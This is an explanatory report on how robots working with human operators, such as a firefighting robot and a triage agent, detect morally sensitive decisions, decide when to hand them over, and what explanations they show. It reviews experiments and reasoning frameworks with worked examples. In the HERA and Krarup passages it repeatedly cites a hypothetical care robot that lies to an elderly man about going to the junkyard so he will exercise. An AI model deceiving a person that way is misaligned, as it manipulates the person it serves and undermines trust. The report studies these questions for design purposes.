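To test whether operators also respond to facts, half of those in each group are told in some of the rescues that there are two victims instead of one. With a good explanation, the number of victims should affect their choices, but the order of the sentences should not. Suppose that d′ rises from 1.3 to 2.1, the second victim raises the share who send the crew in by 25 percentage points, and the order changes that share by 2. As far as this test can show, the explanation would have raised awareness without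 biasing the decision. If the order changed the share by 20 points, the explanation would have raised awareness but also biased the decision. If neither the second victim nor the order made any difference, the operators were probably not using the explanation to decide.

Showing that an effect is absent takes many people. If opinion is evenly split and each person makes one choice, researchers need about 430 operators per version to show, with the usual error rates, that the order shifts choices by less than 10 percentage points. Verhagen and colleagues had 72 volunteers in total. Having each operator make several choices reduces the number needed, but not in proportion, because one person's choices tend to be similar. A fourth group could receive the fuller list of facts drawn up by people on both sides, to show whether the robot's shorter explanation left out anything that changes operators'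 minds.

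## How does a robot recognise a morally sensitive moment?

The firefighting robot can hand a decision to the operator only if it recognises the decision as morally sensitive. It doesn't need to know the right answer to do this. If two patients need intensive care and a hospital has one free bed, a machine can recognise that a patient may die without knowing who should get the bed. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, use a similar case to argue that detection needs only a fairly simple model of human values. They also warn that if the model is inaccurate, the robot will make moral decisions it was never designed to make. If its explanations are inaccurate too, the operator can't tell that this is happening.

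### Learning sensitivity from ratings

For the 2025 simulation, Verhagen and colleagues worked with the Rotterdam Fire Brigade to build a predictor of moral sensitivity. For each of the four kinds of decision, expert firefighters named the four features of a fire they considered most important. The researchers then described two versions of each decision with different values for these features. For instance, the temperature was above the safety threshold in one version of the rescue and below it in the other. In a survey, 54 people rated how morally sensitive each situation was, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (extremely). They also described changes to the situation that would have made their rating clearly higher or lower.

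The survey produced 1,153 data points, and the researchers used them to fit a linear regression for each kind of decision. A linear regression finds a weight for each feature such that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to people's ratings. The researchers dropped one feature, how long the fire had been burning, because its effect was not statistically significant. For sending firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim, the equation is:

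M = 6.47 − 0.050 × R − 1.91 × (temperature below threshold) − 0.48 × (victim close to the fire source)

M is the predicted moral sensitivity, and R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. Each condition in brackets counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't.

In the burning office, 40 minutes remain and the temperature is above the threshold. If the fire source is far from the victim, neither condition holds, and M = 6.47 − 0.050 × 40 = 4.47. M would be 3.47 with 60 minutes left and 5.47 with 20. A temperature above the threshold raises M by as much as losing 38 minutes does.

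The other equations work the same way with different features. When the team decides whether to keep searching or contain the fire, the score depends almost entirely on whether anyone is inside. It starts at 0.37, and one victim adds 4.63. When the team decides whether to extinguish or evacuate first, slow smoke lowers the score by 2.22 compared with fast smoke, and an undiscovered fire source raises it by 1.73.

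### What do the ratings measure?

The decimals suggest more precision than the data can support. Both versions of the rescue gave the building 30 minutes, so people's ratings of them can't show how much a minute matters. The figure of 0.050 must come from the changes people described themselves. Since 54 people rating eight situations give at most 432 ratings, these changes presumably account for most of the 1,153 data points. They show what people think would alter their ratings, and people may be wrong about that. These answers also give only a range, such as "greater than 4", so the researchers must have chosen a number to represent each one.

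Some of the weights look odd, perhaps as a result. In the equation for sending firefighters in to locate the fire source, one victim adds 3.76 to the score but several victims add only 3.26. A decision seems unlikely to become less morally sensitive when more people are in danger.

Another weight in that equation suggests that people were rating more than how much was at stake. A temperature close to the threshold gives a score 0.61 higher than a temperature above it, although the firefighters would be in more danger above it. Perhaps people found the decision most sensitive when the right answer was least clear. If so, the predictor partly measures how hard a decision is. The decision not to attempt a hopeless rescue is easy in that sense, but someone dies as a result, and a human should arguably still answer for it.

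The robot also can't account for a feature that nobody listed. The rescue equation doesn't include the number of victims, so two people in the same office give the same score as one. It also leaves out any promise the operator made to the victim and the crew's own view of the risk. Designers could add these, but each new feature needs its own ratings, and designers are least likely to think of the rare circumstances that matter most at a particular fire.

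The firefighters thought that the fire's duration was important, but their view was overruled because the survey found no significant effect. That may have been right, but a non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect. The people who would have to enter the building, or the families of those trapped inside, might also give different ratings from the 54 people who took part. An average also hides disagreement. If half the raters give a rescue 2 and the other half give it 6, the average is 4, the same as if everyone had rated it moderately sensitive. A decision that divides people so sharply seems a particularly bad one to leave to a robot.

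### When does the robot hand the decision over?

Someone has to set the sensitivity score above which the robot hands a decision to the operator. Verhagen and colleagues had also asked the 54 people how comfortable they would feel if the robot made each decision, from −3 (extremely uncomfortable) to +3 (extremely comfortable). A further regression showed that comfort turned negative at a sensitivity of 4.2. They treated this as the appropriate threshold and built two robots whose thresholds were roughly the same distance from it. The less autonomous robot hands over decisions that score above 3.5, and the more autonomous one hands over only those above 5.0.

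| Minutes left | Predicted sensitivity | Less autonomous robot (3.5) | More autonomous robot (5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.47 | Keeps the decision | Keeps the decision |
| 40 | 4.47 | Hands it over | Keeps the decision |
| 20 | 5.47 | Hands it over | Hands it over |

These cases all assume a high temperature and a distant fire source. The 60-minute case can't arise in the simulation, because the temperature passes the threshold later than that. Over the whole simulation, the less autonomous robot handed 71% of decisions to the volunteers and the more autonomous one handed over 19%.

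Small differences in the time left before the building collapses can change who decides. With 60 minutes left, both robots keep the rescue decision, but with 59 the score is 3.52 and the less autonomous robot hands it over. A 10-minute error in the estimated time to collapse changes the score by half a point. If the building has 25 minutes left, the score should be 5.22 and both robots should hand the decision over. But if they estimate 35 minutes, the score is 4.72 and the more autonomous robot keeps the decision.

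Uncertainty can even lower the score. The decision about locating the fire source comes up when 120 minutes remain. If the temperature is close to the threshold and several people are inside, the score is 4.44, and the less autonomous robot hands the decision to the operator. If nobody knows how many people are inside, the score is 3.45, and both robots keep the decision. Many people would think a human should look even more closely in that case.

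The threshold of 4.2 is the point at which the average rater became uneasy, which is different from the point at which a human ought to decide. As people grow used to robots, they may become comfortable with a robot deciding about a rescue, and the threshold would then rise even though just as many lives would depend on the decision. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is subjective and that no ground truth exists. They defend it as based on human judgement rather than an arbitrary choice, and argue that people's comfort matters for their trust in the robot. That defence is reasonable for an experiment that needed two clearly different robots, but a fire service would have to justify the threshold itself.

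### Using the operator's own priorities

Van der Waa and colleagues avoid the question of whose ratings count by asking the operator. In their simulation, a doctor and an artificial agent triage patients during a pandemic, with too few beds for everyone. The agent gives each patient a base score of 3 for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. Patients with a final score of at least 2.5 go to intensive care, others with at least 1.5 go to the general ward, and the rest go home.

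Before the task, the doctor fills in a questionnaire asking whether to prioritise patients by age, profession, gender or having children. Each stated priority adds 0.25 to the scores of patients who fit it and subtracts 0.25 from the others. If two patients have the same score and only one bed is free, the agent leaves both patients to the doctor.

Suppose the doctor gives priority to people under 60 and to medical staff. A 70-year-old retired teacher with severe symptoms scores 3 − 0.25 − 0.25, or 2.5. A 40-year-old nurse with average symptoms scores 2 + 0.25 + 0.25, also 2.5. If only one intensive-care bed is left, the doctor has to choose between them.

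If the doctor also gives priority to parents, and the nurse has children but the teacher doesn't, the nurse's score rises to 2.75 and the teacher's falls to 2.25. There is no tie, so the agent assigns the nurse to intensive care and the teacher to the general ward without asking the doctor. The scoring rule would send the teacher to the ward even if intensive care had plenty of free beds. Doctors who state more priorities will see fewer ties, so they will be asked to make fewer moral decisions.

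The rule therefore detects only cases that the doctor's stated values don't settle. This is defensible because the agent is applying the doctor's own answers and the doctor can still change the allocation. But few people who tick a box about parents can foresee that it will move a severely ill teacher out of intensive care. The researchers deliberately kept the rules simple so that the agents would be predictable in an exploratory study with seven health professionals, and they didn't present the rules as a finished detector.

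Routine decisions can also create moral ones. Most of the professionals felt they had to keep watching the agent's patients as well as their own, because each bed the agent filled left fewer for everyone else. Giving the second-to-last bed to a patient who clearly needs it involves no tie, but it may leave the doctor with a very hard choice ten minutes later. The firefighting equations don't account for this effect either, because they score each decision separately.

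### Could a language model do better?

Given a description of the scene, a language model can include a promise, a child or a second crew on its way in its explanation, even if nobody listed those features in advance. But a fire produces a lot of information that doesn't matter morally, and the model has to select what does.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with lay people at identifying the morally relevant features of a case. The first 12 cases were short, came from earlier research and mentioned little besides what matters morally. Human judges rated four of the models better than people and none worse. The researchers then prepared 12 new cases, removing the morally loaded language and mixing the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. On these, three models did worse than people and none did better. The differences were modest,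 since the judges would prefer even the weakest model's answer to the human one about 41% of the time. The human answers also had an advantage, because the researchers had picked the best one for each case.

Those models are now old, and results for newer ones are more encouraging. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added unrelated stories, irrelevant details or old chat histories and asked again. The additions often changed how many features a model listed but had little effect on what the features were about. Each model's lists with and without the additions had an average similarity in meaning between 0.80 and 0.86, on a measure where 1 is the maximum and lists for unrelated cases average 0.61.

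Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could pass this test without being sensitive to anything, by giving the same generic answer every time. At a fire, a model that reported "human life is at stake" at every doorway would be consistent but wouldn't help the operator. All 1,000 cases also had moral content by design, so the experiment couldn't measure how often a model finds a moral issue where there is none.

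Irrelevant material seems to affect models' moral judgements. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that negative distractors led models to choose less moral actions and to disapprove more of other people's behaviour. A model might therefore list the same features of a scene with or without a distractor, but judge them differently. This suggests asking the model what matters in the scene rather than for a score from 0 to 6, which is already a judgement.

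Wording can matter even more. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) put nine models in charge of three simulated tasks with a moral dilemma. In one, a model monitoring an industrial plant could stop a chemical leak but was instructed to wait for a legal review. Paraphrasing a situation without changing any morally relevant fact changed a model's rate of acting by up to 99 percentage points.

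The experiment measured models' decisions rather than their ability to recognise morally sensitive moments, but its tests would also suit a detector. In one test, a model may change its answer as the harm grows but must not switch back. Designers could describe the same rescue with 60, 40 and 20 minutes left, using five wordings for each, and check that the sensitivity score rises as time runs out and stays the same across wordings. The regression passes the wording check automatically because it uses only the measured values.

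The two methods might work well together. The robot could hand a decision to the operator if the equation puts it above the threshold, or if a language model identifies something serious that the equation leaves out. The robot would then miss fewer moral decisions but interrupt the operator more often.

### Missed cases and needless alarms

If 4.2 is the right threshold, the less autonomous robot raises needless alarms for decisions that score between 3.5 and 4.2. The more autonomous robot misses those between 4.2 and 5.0, including the rescue with 40 minutes left. The operator can correct a miss by taking over the decision, but volunteers did this for only about 27% of the decisions that the more autonomous robot kept in that range. Needless alarms annoy operators straight away, but a missed decision may go unnoticed, so a fire service that relied on operators' complaints would tend to set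 its thresholds too high.

A better way to set them is to start from how bad each error is. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) does this for a different problem, in which a robot run by a language model must decide whether to carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Carrying out an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 20, and asking about a clear one has a penalty of 1. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2, because the person may insist. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should therefore carry it out only when the probability that it is clear is more than 18/19, or about 95%. In tests on written instructions, the system carried out none of the 142 unsafe ones.

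The same reasoning gives a threshold for moral decisions. The robot should hand a decision over when

probability that it is morally sensitive > cost of a needless alarm / (cost of a needless alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5%. The weighting is still a value judgement, and Derner describes his own as a preference rather than an estimate. But a fire service can discuss how many needless alarms it would accept to avoid one missed decision more easily than it can discuss a comfort score of 4.2.

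The robot needs a probability to use the formula, and M isn't one. We can't tell from a score of 4.47 how often a panel of firefighters would call such a moment sensitive. To find out, designers would have to collect the panel's verdicts on many moments and calculate the share judged sensitive at each score. A language model's confidence needs similar calibration. Derner asked his models the same question ten times, but the votes were often unanimous and so gave little indication of how doubtful a case was. With two of six model set-ups, a robot that relied on the vote alone never carried out a clear instruction. Combining the vote with graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk solved the problem.

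Needless alarms also do more harm when there are many of them. Suppose that 20 of 100 decisions are morally sensitive, and the robot flags 18 of them but also 40 of the 80 ordinary ones. More than two-thirds of its alarms are then needless. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who receive too many requests to check something may start approving them without much thought. An operator who does so will also give too little thought to some of the 18 decisions that the robot rightly flagged.

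## What can the explanation say?

After handing over the decision about the victim in the burning office, the robot has to put something on the operator's screen. In the 2025 experiment by Verhagen and colleagues, every volunteer saw at least the situation, the options, who was to decide and the predicted moral sensitivity. For this victim, such a message might read:

> A critically injured victim is in a burning office. There are 40 minutes until collapse, and the temperature is above the safety threshold. The predicted moral sensitivity is 4.5 out of 6. You decide whether to send firefighters in or keep them out.

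The operator now knows that the decision matters but still has to work out why. Designers can add several kinds of content to help, but each makes some things easier to notice and others easier to miss.

### The robot's track record

A confidence explanation helps the operator judge whether to trust the robot. Van der Waa and colleagues would prefer the robot to show how it did in similar past situations, but reviewing those takes time and effort. Their minimal version gives only the number of similar situations in which the robot was right:

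> In 17 of 20 similar fires, the estimated time to collapse was within 10 minutes of the actual time.

To produce this sentence, the robot needs a record of past fires, a rule for which of them count as similar, and a standard for judging whether it was right. The choice of rule can greatly change the success rate it reports. For example, the robot may have been right in 17 of 20 fires in the same type of building, but in only 3 of the 5 that were also this hot. Even 20 cases is a small sample. A robot that was right in 17 of them could plausibly have a long-run success rate between 64% and 95%.

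The message also omits what happened in the other three fires. If all three buildings collapsed early, the operator would want to know. The robot can check its estimate only in buildings that collapsed, so its record excludes fires that crews put out in time.

A track record makes sense for estimates like this one, which turn out to be right or wrong, but much less sense for the moral decision. Reckless decisions sometimes end well, so a past rescue wasn't necessarily the right decision just because everyone came out alive.

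Confidence figures can bias the decision if they cover only some of the risks. Suppose the robot has a good record of predicting collapse times but no record of predicting victims' chances of survival. The screen then shows "17 of 20" next to the danger to the crew and nothing next to the danger to the victim, so the crew's danger may look like the only solid fact. Stating that the robot has no record on survival would at least show the operator what is missing.

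### What moved the score

Verhagen and colleagues gave some of their volunteers feature contributions, which show how much each fact about the fire raised or lowered the predicted moral sensitivity. They calculated these with SHAP, a method based on Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing joint earnings fairly among partners. SHAP divides the difference between the fire's score and a baseline among the fire's features.

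SHAP starts from the baseline, usually the average score, which is what the robot would predict without any information about this particular fire. It then adds one feature at a time and records how much the prediction changes. Because the change can depend on which features came before, SHAP averages it over all possible orders to get each feature's contribution. The baseline and the contributions always add up to the prediction.

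With a linear equation whose features vary independently of each other, the order makes no difference, and the calculation is short:

contribution = coefficient × (value in this fire − average value)

In the rescue equation, the coefficient for the minutes left is −0.050. If the average rescue decision comes up with 75 minutes left, then 40 minutes contributes −0.050 × (40 − 75), or +1.75. Suppose also that the temperature is below the threshold in half of all rescues and that half of all victims are close to the fire source. The high temperature then contributes −1.91 × (0 − 0.5), or +0.955, and the victim's distance from the source contributes +0.24. The baseline is the equation's result for the average rescue, which is 1.525, and 1.525 + 1.75 + 0.955 + 0.24 = 4.47. On the operator's screen, this would become:

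> Baseline sensitivity: 1.5. 40 minutes to collapse: +1.8. Temperature above threshold: +1.0. Victim far from fire source: +0.2. Predicted sensitivity: 4.5.

In a real fire, the features are not independent, because less time usually goes with more heat. Once the robot has taken the 40 minutes into account, the temperature adds little information, so some of the effect that would have been attributed to the temperature, had the robot considered it first, is attributed to the time instead. Verhagen and colleagues cite a version of SHAP for dependent features, so their figures need not match this simple formula.

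The contributions also depend on what the robot treats as average. If the average rescue had 45 minutes left instead of 75, the 40 minutes would contribute only 0.25, and the heat would look like the main reason, even though the fire and the predicted sensitivity would be the same. An operator who sees only the bars on the screen cannot tell that they depend on this average.

This format is good at exposing flaws in the robot. The operator in the example can see that the score went up because the victim is *far* from the fire source, and may well wonder why. Van der Waa and colleagues also value feature contributions for revealing biases that need correcting. But they warn that people interpret these contributions differently, that the contributions can be misleading or even manipulated, and that they show which feature mattered but not why. If a feature such as the number of victims is missing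 from the equation, the operator can't tell whether the robot found it unimportant or never considered it.

This format is most likely to bias the decision by being misread. The numbers show why the decision is sensitive and don't count for or against either option. Having only 40 minutes makes entry more dangerous, but it also makes the rescue more urgent. An operator in a hurry could easily read "+1.8" as 1.8 points of danger and keep the crew outside.

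Some feature explanations involve no such calculation. For their triage simulation, van der Waa and colleagues asked ten non-experts to assign care to 16 patients and rate how much each fact about a patient had mattered. When the artificial agent advised a type of care, it listed the five facts that the non-experts had mentioned most for that type. Such a list is quicker to read than a set of contributions, but it shows what non-experts cared about, and a doctor could mistake their habits for medical reasons.

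### Why this rather than that?

When people ask why something happened, they often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation names the alternative and gives only the facts that made the difference, which keeps it short. According to van der Waa and colleagues, the hard part is knowing which alternative the person means. They think robots can identify it when there are only two possibilities, when the alternative is always the same, or when people have time to state it.

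The allocation of a decision meets the first of these conditions, because either the operator decides or the robot does. With the temperature below the threshold, the rescue would have scored 4.47 − 1.91, or 2.56, which is under the less autonomous robot's limit of 3.5, so that robot can report:

> This decision is yours because the temperature is above the safety threshold. If it were below, the robot would keep the decision.

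The robot could just as truthfully say that it would have kept the decision if 60 minutes had been left. That explanation makes the operator think about time instead of heat. Verhagen and colleagues left explanations of this kind to future work, so their experiment can't show whether the difference matters.

The choice of alternative has more influence when the explanation is about the rescue itself. Suppose a second crew with better equipment is ten minutes away. If the robot compares sending the first crew in now with keeping everyone out, it can truthfully report that going in gives the victim a chance of survival, which is a reason to go in at once. If it compares going in now with going in ten minutes later, it can also truthfully report that the crew would have to manage without the better equipment, which is a reason to wait.

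Letting the operator choose the comparison takes that choice away from the robot's designers, but it doesn't guarantee a balanced picture. An operator who already wants to send the crew in may only ask how that compares with letting the victim die, and never ask about waiting.

### What may happen to whom

Other volunteers in the 2025 experiment saw the potential consequences of both options. The robot did not work these out. The researchers wrote them by hand before the experiment, using their knowledge of the tasks, and made the display look as similar as possible to the one with feature contributions. For the burning office, a list in this format might be:

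> If you send firefighters in, the victim may survive, but the firefighters may be injured or die. If you keep the firefighters out, they stay safe, but the victim may die.

Unlike the previous messages, this one draws attention to the people affected. It also makes clear that keeping the crew outside is a choice that also has a victim. But it gives no information about the robot, so it can't help an operator discover that the robot has misjudged the situation.

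"Firefighters may die" could describe a 2% risk or a 60% risk, and an operator who reads it will probably imagine something in between. Severe outcomes can also distract the operator from more likely ones. In the 2025 simulation, firefighters sent into conditions that were too dangerous always turned back, so the realistic bad outcome was a failed rescue. A list that mentioned only firefighter deaths would have made entry look worse than it was.

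Writing the list by hand is practical when designers know in advance which four kinds of decision will come up. They can check that both options get the same treatment, and nothing unexpected will appear on the screen. But they can include only what they foresaw. A robot that generated its own list would need a model of what causes what in a burning building, and its mistakes would be harder to catch beforehand.

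Because this format is so close to utilitarianism, it leaves out other moral considerations besides the operator's promise to the victim. It doesn't mention whether the firefighters have consented to this particular risk, or whether it is fair to send the crew that already went into the last two dangerous buildings. It also leaves out the fire service's duties to its own staff and to anyone trapped in a fire, which don't depend on how this rescue turns out.

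Any of these can be rewritten as a consequence, as a defender of the format might reply, but other consequences can then outweigh it. Breaking a promise, for instance, disappoints the victim and damages trust in the fire service. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) gives the example of a care robot that gets an elderly man to exercise by lying to him that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. The wrongness of the lie can be modeled as a bad consequence, the man's false belief, with a value of −1, which is easily outweighed by the +5 for his health. If the −1 is instead attached to the act of lying itself, a principle that rules out bad acts forbids the lie however much his health improves. Similarly, if the robot lists the victim's disappointment among the consequences, the operator will weigh it against a firefighter's life, which many people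 would say misses the point of a promise.

The simplest remedy is to add a line for what the list leaves out, such as "You told the victim that help is coming" or "The crew agreed to enter only below the threshold." The robot can report these as facts if someone has recorded them.

### One plan, several principles

A more ambitious approach is to work out what different moral principles imply for each option. The software library HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) does this. Lindner and colleagues argue that a robot should be able to apply several principles, partly so that it can signal uncertainty when the principles conflict and ask people what they think is right.

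To use HERA, a designer lists the possible actions and consequences in a situation, and specifies which causes which and what the agent intends. The designer also gives each action and consequence a number for how good or bad it is. HERA then checks every option against principles written as logical formulas.

The burning office fits this scheme if we simplify it. Suppose that sending the crew in is certain to save the victim and certain to leave one firefighter with serious burns, while keeping them out means that the victim dies. The victim's survival counts +10 and death −10. The burns count −3 and avoiding them +3. Five principles from the work on HERA and related systems then give these results:

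| Principle | Test | Send the crew in | Keep them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | No other option has a higher total | Permits (10 − 3 = 7) | Forbids (−10 + 3 = −7) |
| Do-no-harm | The option causes nothing bad | Forbids | Permits |
| Deontology, in a simple form | The act is not bad in itself | Permits | Permits |
| Pareto principle | No other option is better in some respect and worse in none | Permits | Permits |
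| Double effect | Any harm is an unintended side effect of a greater good, not a means to it | Permits | Does not apply |

Utilitarianism and the do-no-harm principle lead to opposite verdicts on the same rescue because HERA treats inaction as causing nothing. Under this rule, sending the crew in causes the burns, but keeping them out does not cause the victim's death in the fire.

Such disagreements may help identify hard cases. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which people found a dilemma difficult exactly when utilitarianism and the Pareto principle disagreed about it. Here the two principles disagree about keeping the crew out. If the victim were certain to die either way, both would forbid sending the crew in, because a rescue attempt would leave a firefighter burned without saving the victim.

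The robot could present the conflict like this:

Utilitarianism requires sending the crew in because saving the victim outweighs a firefighter's burns, but the do-no-harm principle requires keeping the crew out because sending them in would cause those burns.

An operator who reads this learns that their own order would cause the burns, while the fire would cause the victim's death. The list of consequences doesn't include this distinction, which some people will find important and others will see as an excuse for leaving someone to die.

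The verdicts depend heavily on how the designer describes the situation, even though they look objective. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney make this point about the trolley problem, in which a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley onto another track, where it will kill someone else. Many textbooks claim that deontology forbids pulling the lever. HERA permits it, because pulling a lever isn't bad in itself, unless the designer equates pulling it with killing and gives the act a negative value. Likewise, in the fire example, deontology forbids the rescue if the designer describes sending the crew in as breaking an agreement with them and counts that as a bad act. If the designer counts the burns as 12 instead of 3, the utilitarian verdict reverses. The robot's message would not include any of these decisions by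 the designer.

The models also don't represent the people involved as separate agents, so HERA can't take into account that the burned firefighter had volunteered. Lindner and colleagues extended HERA to handle uncertainty about what people value, but left uncertainty about what causes what to future work. That omission matters at a fire, where operators rarely know whether a rescue will succeed or whether someone will get burned.

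### Comparing plans on request

*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) combines moral principles with contrastive explanations. The paper's system lets a person suggest a change to a robot's plan and choose the principle for judging it. In one example, a care robot plans to lie to its owner to make him exercise, and a supervisor suggests begging him instead. The system makes a new plan that includes begging and excludes lying. Under deontology, it reports that the original plan is impermissible because lying is bad, and that the new plan is permissible because begging is not bad.

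The system in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) first looks for a plan that satisfies both the suggestion and the principle. If there is none, it drops the principle, plans again and explains why the result is impermissible. At the fire, an operator could ask why the robot's plan keeps the crew out rather than sending them in, and choose the do-no-harm principle. No rescue plan satisfies that principle here, so the system would construct one that violates it and report that the plan causes the burns.

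The explanation should include every reason that would have to change for the plan to become acceptable. Suppose a rescue plan involves both breaking the agreement with the crew and lying to the victim. Under deontology, either act is enough to rule the plan out. If the robot mentions only the lie, the operator may drop the lie and believe the plan is now acceptable. The 2022 system avoids this by naming every bad act that someone would have to remove.

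Its main example reveals a different problem. A railway conductor asks why the system won't divert a trolley that is about to kill five people onto a track where it will kill one. The system answers that diverting it would cause a death, which the do-no-harm principle forbids. The conductor asks again under utilitarianism, learns that saving five lives is better than saving one, and diverts the trolley. But for the second answer, the system applies the do-no-harm principle to doing nothing and utilitarianism to diverting, so both options come out as permissible and the conductor never learns that utilitarianism forbids doing nothing.

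An operator could use such a system to keep changing principles until one allowed what they already wanted to do. Applying each principle to both options would make this harder, but it would also encourage the operator to count verdicts as if they were votes. In the table for the burning office, four principles permit sending the crew in and three permit keeping them out, but a designer could change those totals by adding or removing a principle.

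Krarup and colleagues also tested whether people can learn a robot's principle from its explanations. They analysed answers from 245 people, who each read one explanation of the robot's verdict on the trolley problem and then predicted its verdict on a case in which the only way to save five people is to push a man off a bridge. Those who read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing him than did those who read a deontological or do-no-harm one. Whether the explanation also covered the alternative made no significant difference. The participants were told to set their own moral views aside, so the result concerns their understanding of the robot. People can understand a robot's principle without noticing anything new about the decision they face.

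### Choosing what to show

| Content | Information about the situation | Information about the robot | Likeliest route to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Almost none | How often it was right in similar cases | A figure next to one risk makes the others look less real |
| Feature contributions | Which measured facts are unusual | How it arrived at the sensitivity score | The operator reads a plus sign as a reason against entry |
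| Contrastive explanation | What separates two alternatives | What would have changed its allocation | Someone picks an alternative that favours one side |
| Potential consequences | Who may be helped or harmed by each option | None | One option gets a longer or grimmer list |
| Several moral principles | Which moral considerations conflict | Which principles it applies | The operator treats the verdicts as votes or recommendations |

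Feature contributions and contrastive explanations suit the robot's own decisions best. Van der Waa and colleagues recommend a contrastive explanation for why the robot assigned a decision to the operator or to itself. They prefer feature contributions for a decision the robot intends to make, because the alternative is less clear. For the operator's decision about the victim, it is more useful to explain the consequences and the relevant promises and agreements. A track record should appear next to the estimate it supports.

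An operator shown everything at once would take too long to read it. The six sample messages set apart in this account of the fire total about 150 words, or nearly 40 seconds of reading at four words a second. In the 2025 simulation, six seconds of real time represented one minute, so an operator who began reading them with 40 simulated minutes left would have fewer than 34 when they finished.

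## Do explanations make operators notice and take up moral decisions?

For the decision about the victim in the burning office, an operator could read the robot's list of potential consequences and carry on as before, even though such a list seems to be the most useful thing a robot can show. In their 2025 experiment, Verhagen and colleagues tested whether explanations change what operators do by comparing how often volunteers took decisions away from the robot after seeing different explanations.

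### The firefighting experiment

The 72 volunteers came from the researchers' university and personal contacts. Nearly all were under 35, and almost two-thirds had at least a master's degree. Each volunteer saw feature contributions, potential consequences, or a plain message with neither. Everyone worked with both the less autonomous and the more autonomous robot.

The researchers made sure the three groups were similar in age, education, gaming experience, appetite for risk, trust in technology and agreement with utilitarianism. Agreement with utilitarianism matters because a committed utilitarian might respond more strongly to a list of consequences.

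After a tutorial, each volunteer spent up to 15 minutes searching 14 offices for victims with one robot, then repeated the task in a second building with the other robot. Whenever a decision came up, the robot sent a message with its allocation. The volunteer could accept the allocation, take over a decision the robot had kept, or give back a decision the robot had handed over. Twice during each task, the simulation paused for questions about the fire and the robot. Volunteers filled out surveys after each task, and the researchers interviewed 22 of them about why they had or hadn't stepped in.

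Even the plain message included the predicted moral sensitivity, so the experiment can show only what consequences or feature contributions add to that number, not how any of the messages compares with a robot that allocates decisions without comment.

### More takeovers with potential consequences

The researchers calculated an agreement rate for each volunteer with each robot, which is the share of the robot's allocations that the volunteer left unchanged. When the 144 rates are ranked from lowest to highest, the average rank is 59 for volunteers who saw potential consequences, 78 for those who saw feature contributions and 80 for those who saw the plain message. If the groups did not differ, each average would be about 72.5. Volunteers who saw potential consequences had significantly lower agreement rates than each of the other two groups (p < 0.05). Feature contributions made almost no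 difference compared with the plain message.

Volunteers can override an allocation in either direction, so the researchers also counted what they did with each decision. Volunteers who saw potential consequences took over more decisions than expected if the explanation made no difference, and those who saw the plain message took over fewer. The association was statistically significant (χ²(4) = 27.90, p < 0.0001) but small, with a Cramér's V of 0.086 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The explanation a volunteer saw is therefore a poor predictor of what they will do with any particular decision.

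The p-value also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The published figures imply about 1,900 decisions, or 26 per volunteer, and the test treats them as if 1,900 different people had made one decision each. But someone who takes over one decision is more likely to take over the next. If the decisions of the same person had a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction would reduce the test statistic from 27.90 to about 8, below the 9.49 needed for significance.

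The comparison of agreement rates avoids this problem because it compares volunteers rather than single decisions. It was one of five outcomes that the researchers tested, and the only one on which the type of explanation had a significant effect:

| Outcome | Effect of the explanation | Effect of the robot's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability | Not significant (p = 0.25) | Not significant (p = 0.34) |
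| Trust in the robot's morals | Not significant (p = 0.26) | Higher for the less autonomous robot (p < 0.005) |
| Agreement that volunteers reported in the survey | Not significant | Higher for the less autonomous robot (p < 0.01) |
| Share of allocations that volunteers left unchanged | Lower with potential consequences (p < 0.05) | Higher for the less autonomous robot (p < 0.0001) |
| Meaningful human control | Not significant (p = 0.17) | Higher for the less autonomous robot (p < 0.05) |

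Even if explanations had no effect, five independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time. But one of the predictions Verhagen and colleagues registered beforehand was that volunteers would override the more autonomous robot more often if it explained potential consequences. So the effect is probably real, but one experiment of this size isn't enough to be sure.

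The non-significant results don't rule out an effect either. With about 24 volunteers per explanation, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, around 0.8 standard deviations. The study could have missed a moderate effect of an explanation on people's trust.

### Did volunteers pick out the sensitive decisions?

Ideally, an explanation makes operators take over more of the sensitive decisions and leave the rest to the robot. With the more autonomous robot, explanations that showed potential consequences had roughly this effect. Volunteers who saw them took over a larger share of decisions once the predicted sensitivity exceeded 4.1, while the share stayed flat among those who saw feature contributions or the plain message. The less autonomous robot couldn't produce this pattern because it handed over every decision above 3.5, and the explanations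 made only a modest difference there.

This is the study's most encouraging result but one of its least certain. The researchers saw the rise in a graph and report no statistical test of it. Each point in the graph represents an average of about 25 decisions. If volunteers took control of 30% of 25 decisions, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 18 percentage points.

The score also partly reflects the kind of decision. In one of the two buildings, nobody knew how many victims there were. The researchers' equation gives any decision there about whether to keep searching or contain the fire a score between 4.1 and 4.8, however the fire develops. These decisions must make up much of the range in which takeovers rose. The researchers wrote a separate list of consequences for each kind of decision, and perhaps the list for this one was especially striking. If so, volunteers were responding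 to one well-written message and very little to the sensitivity of the situation.

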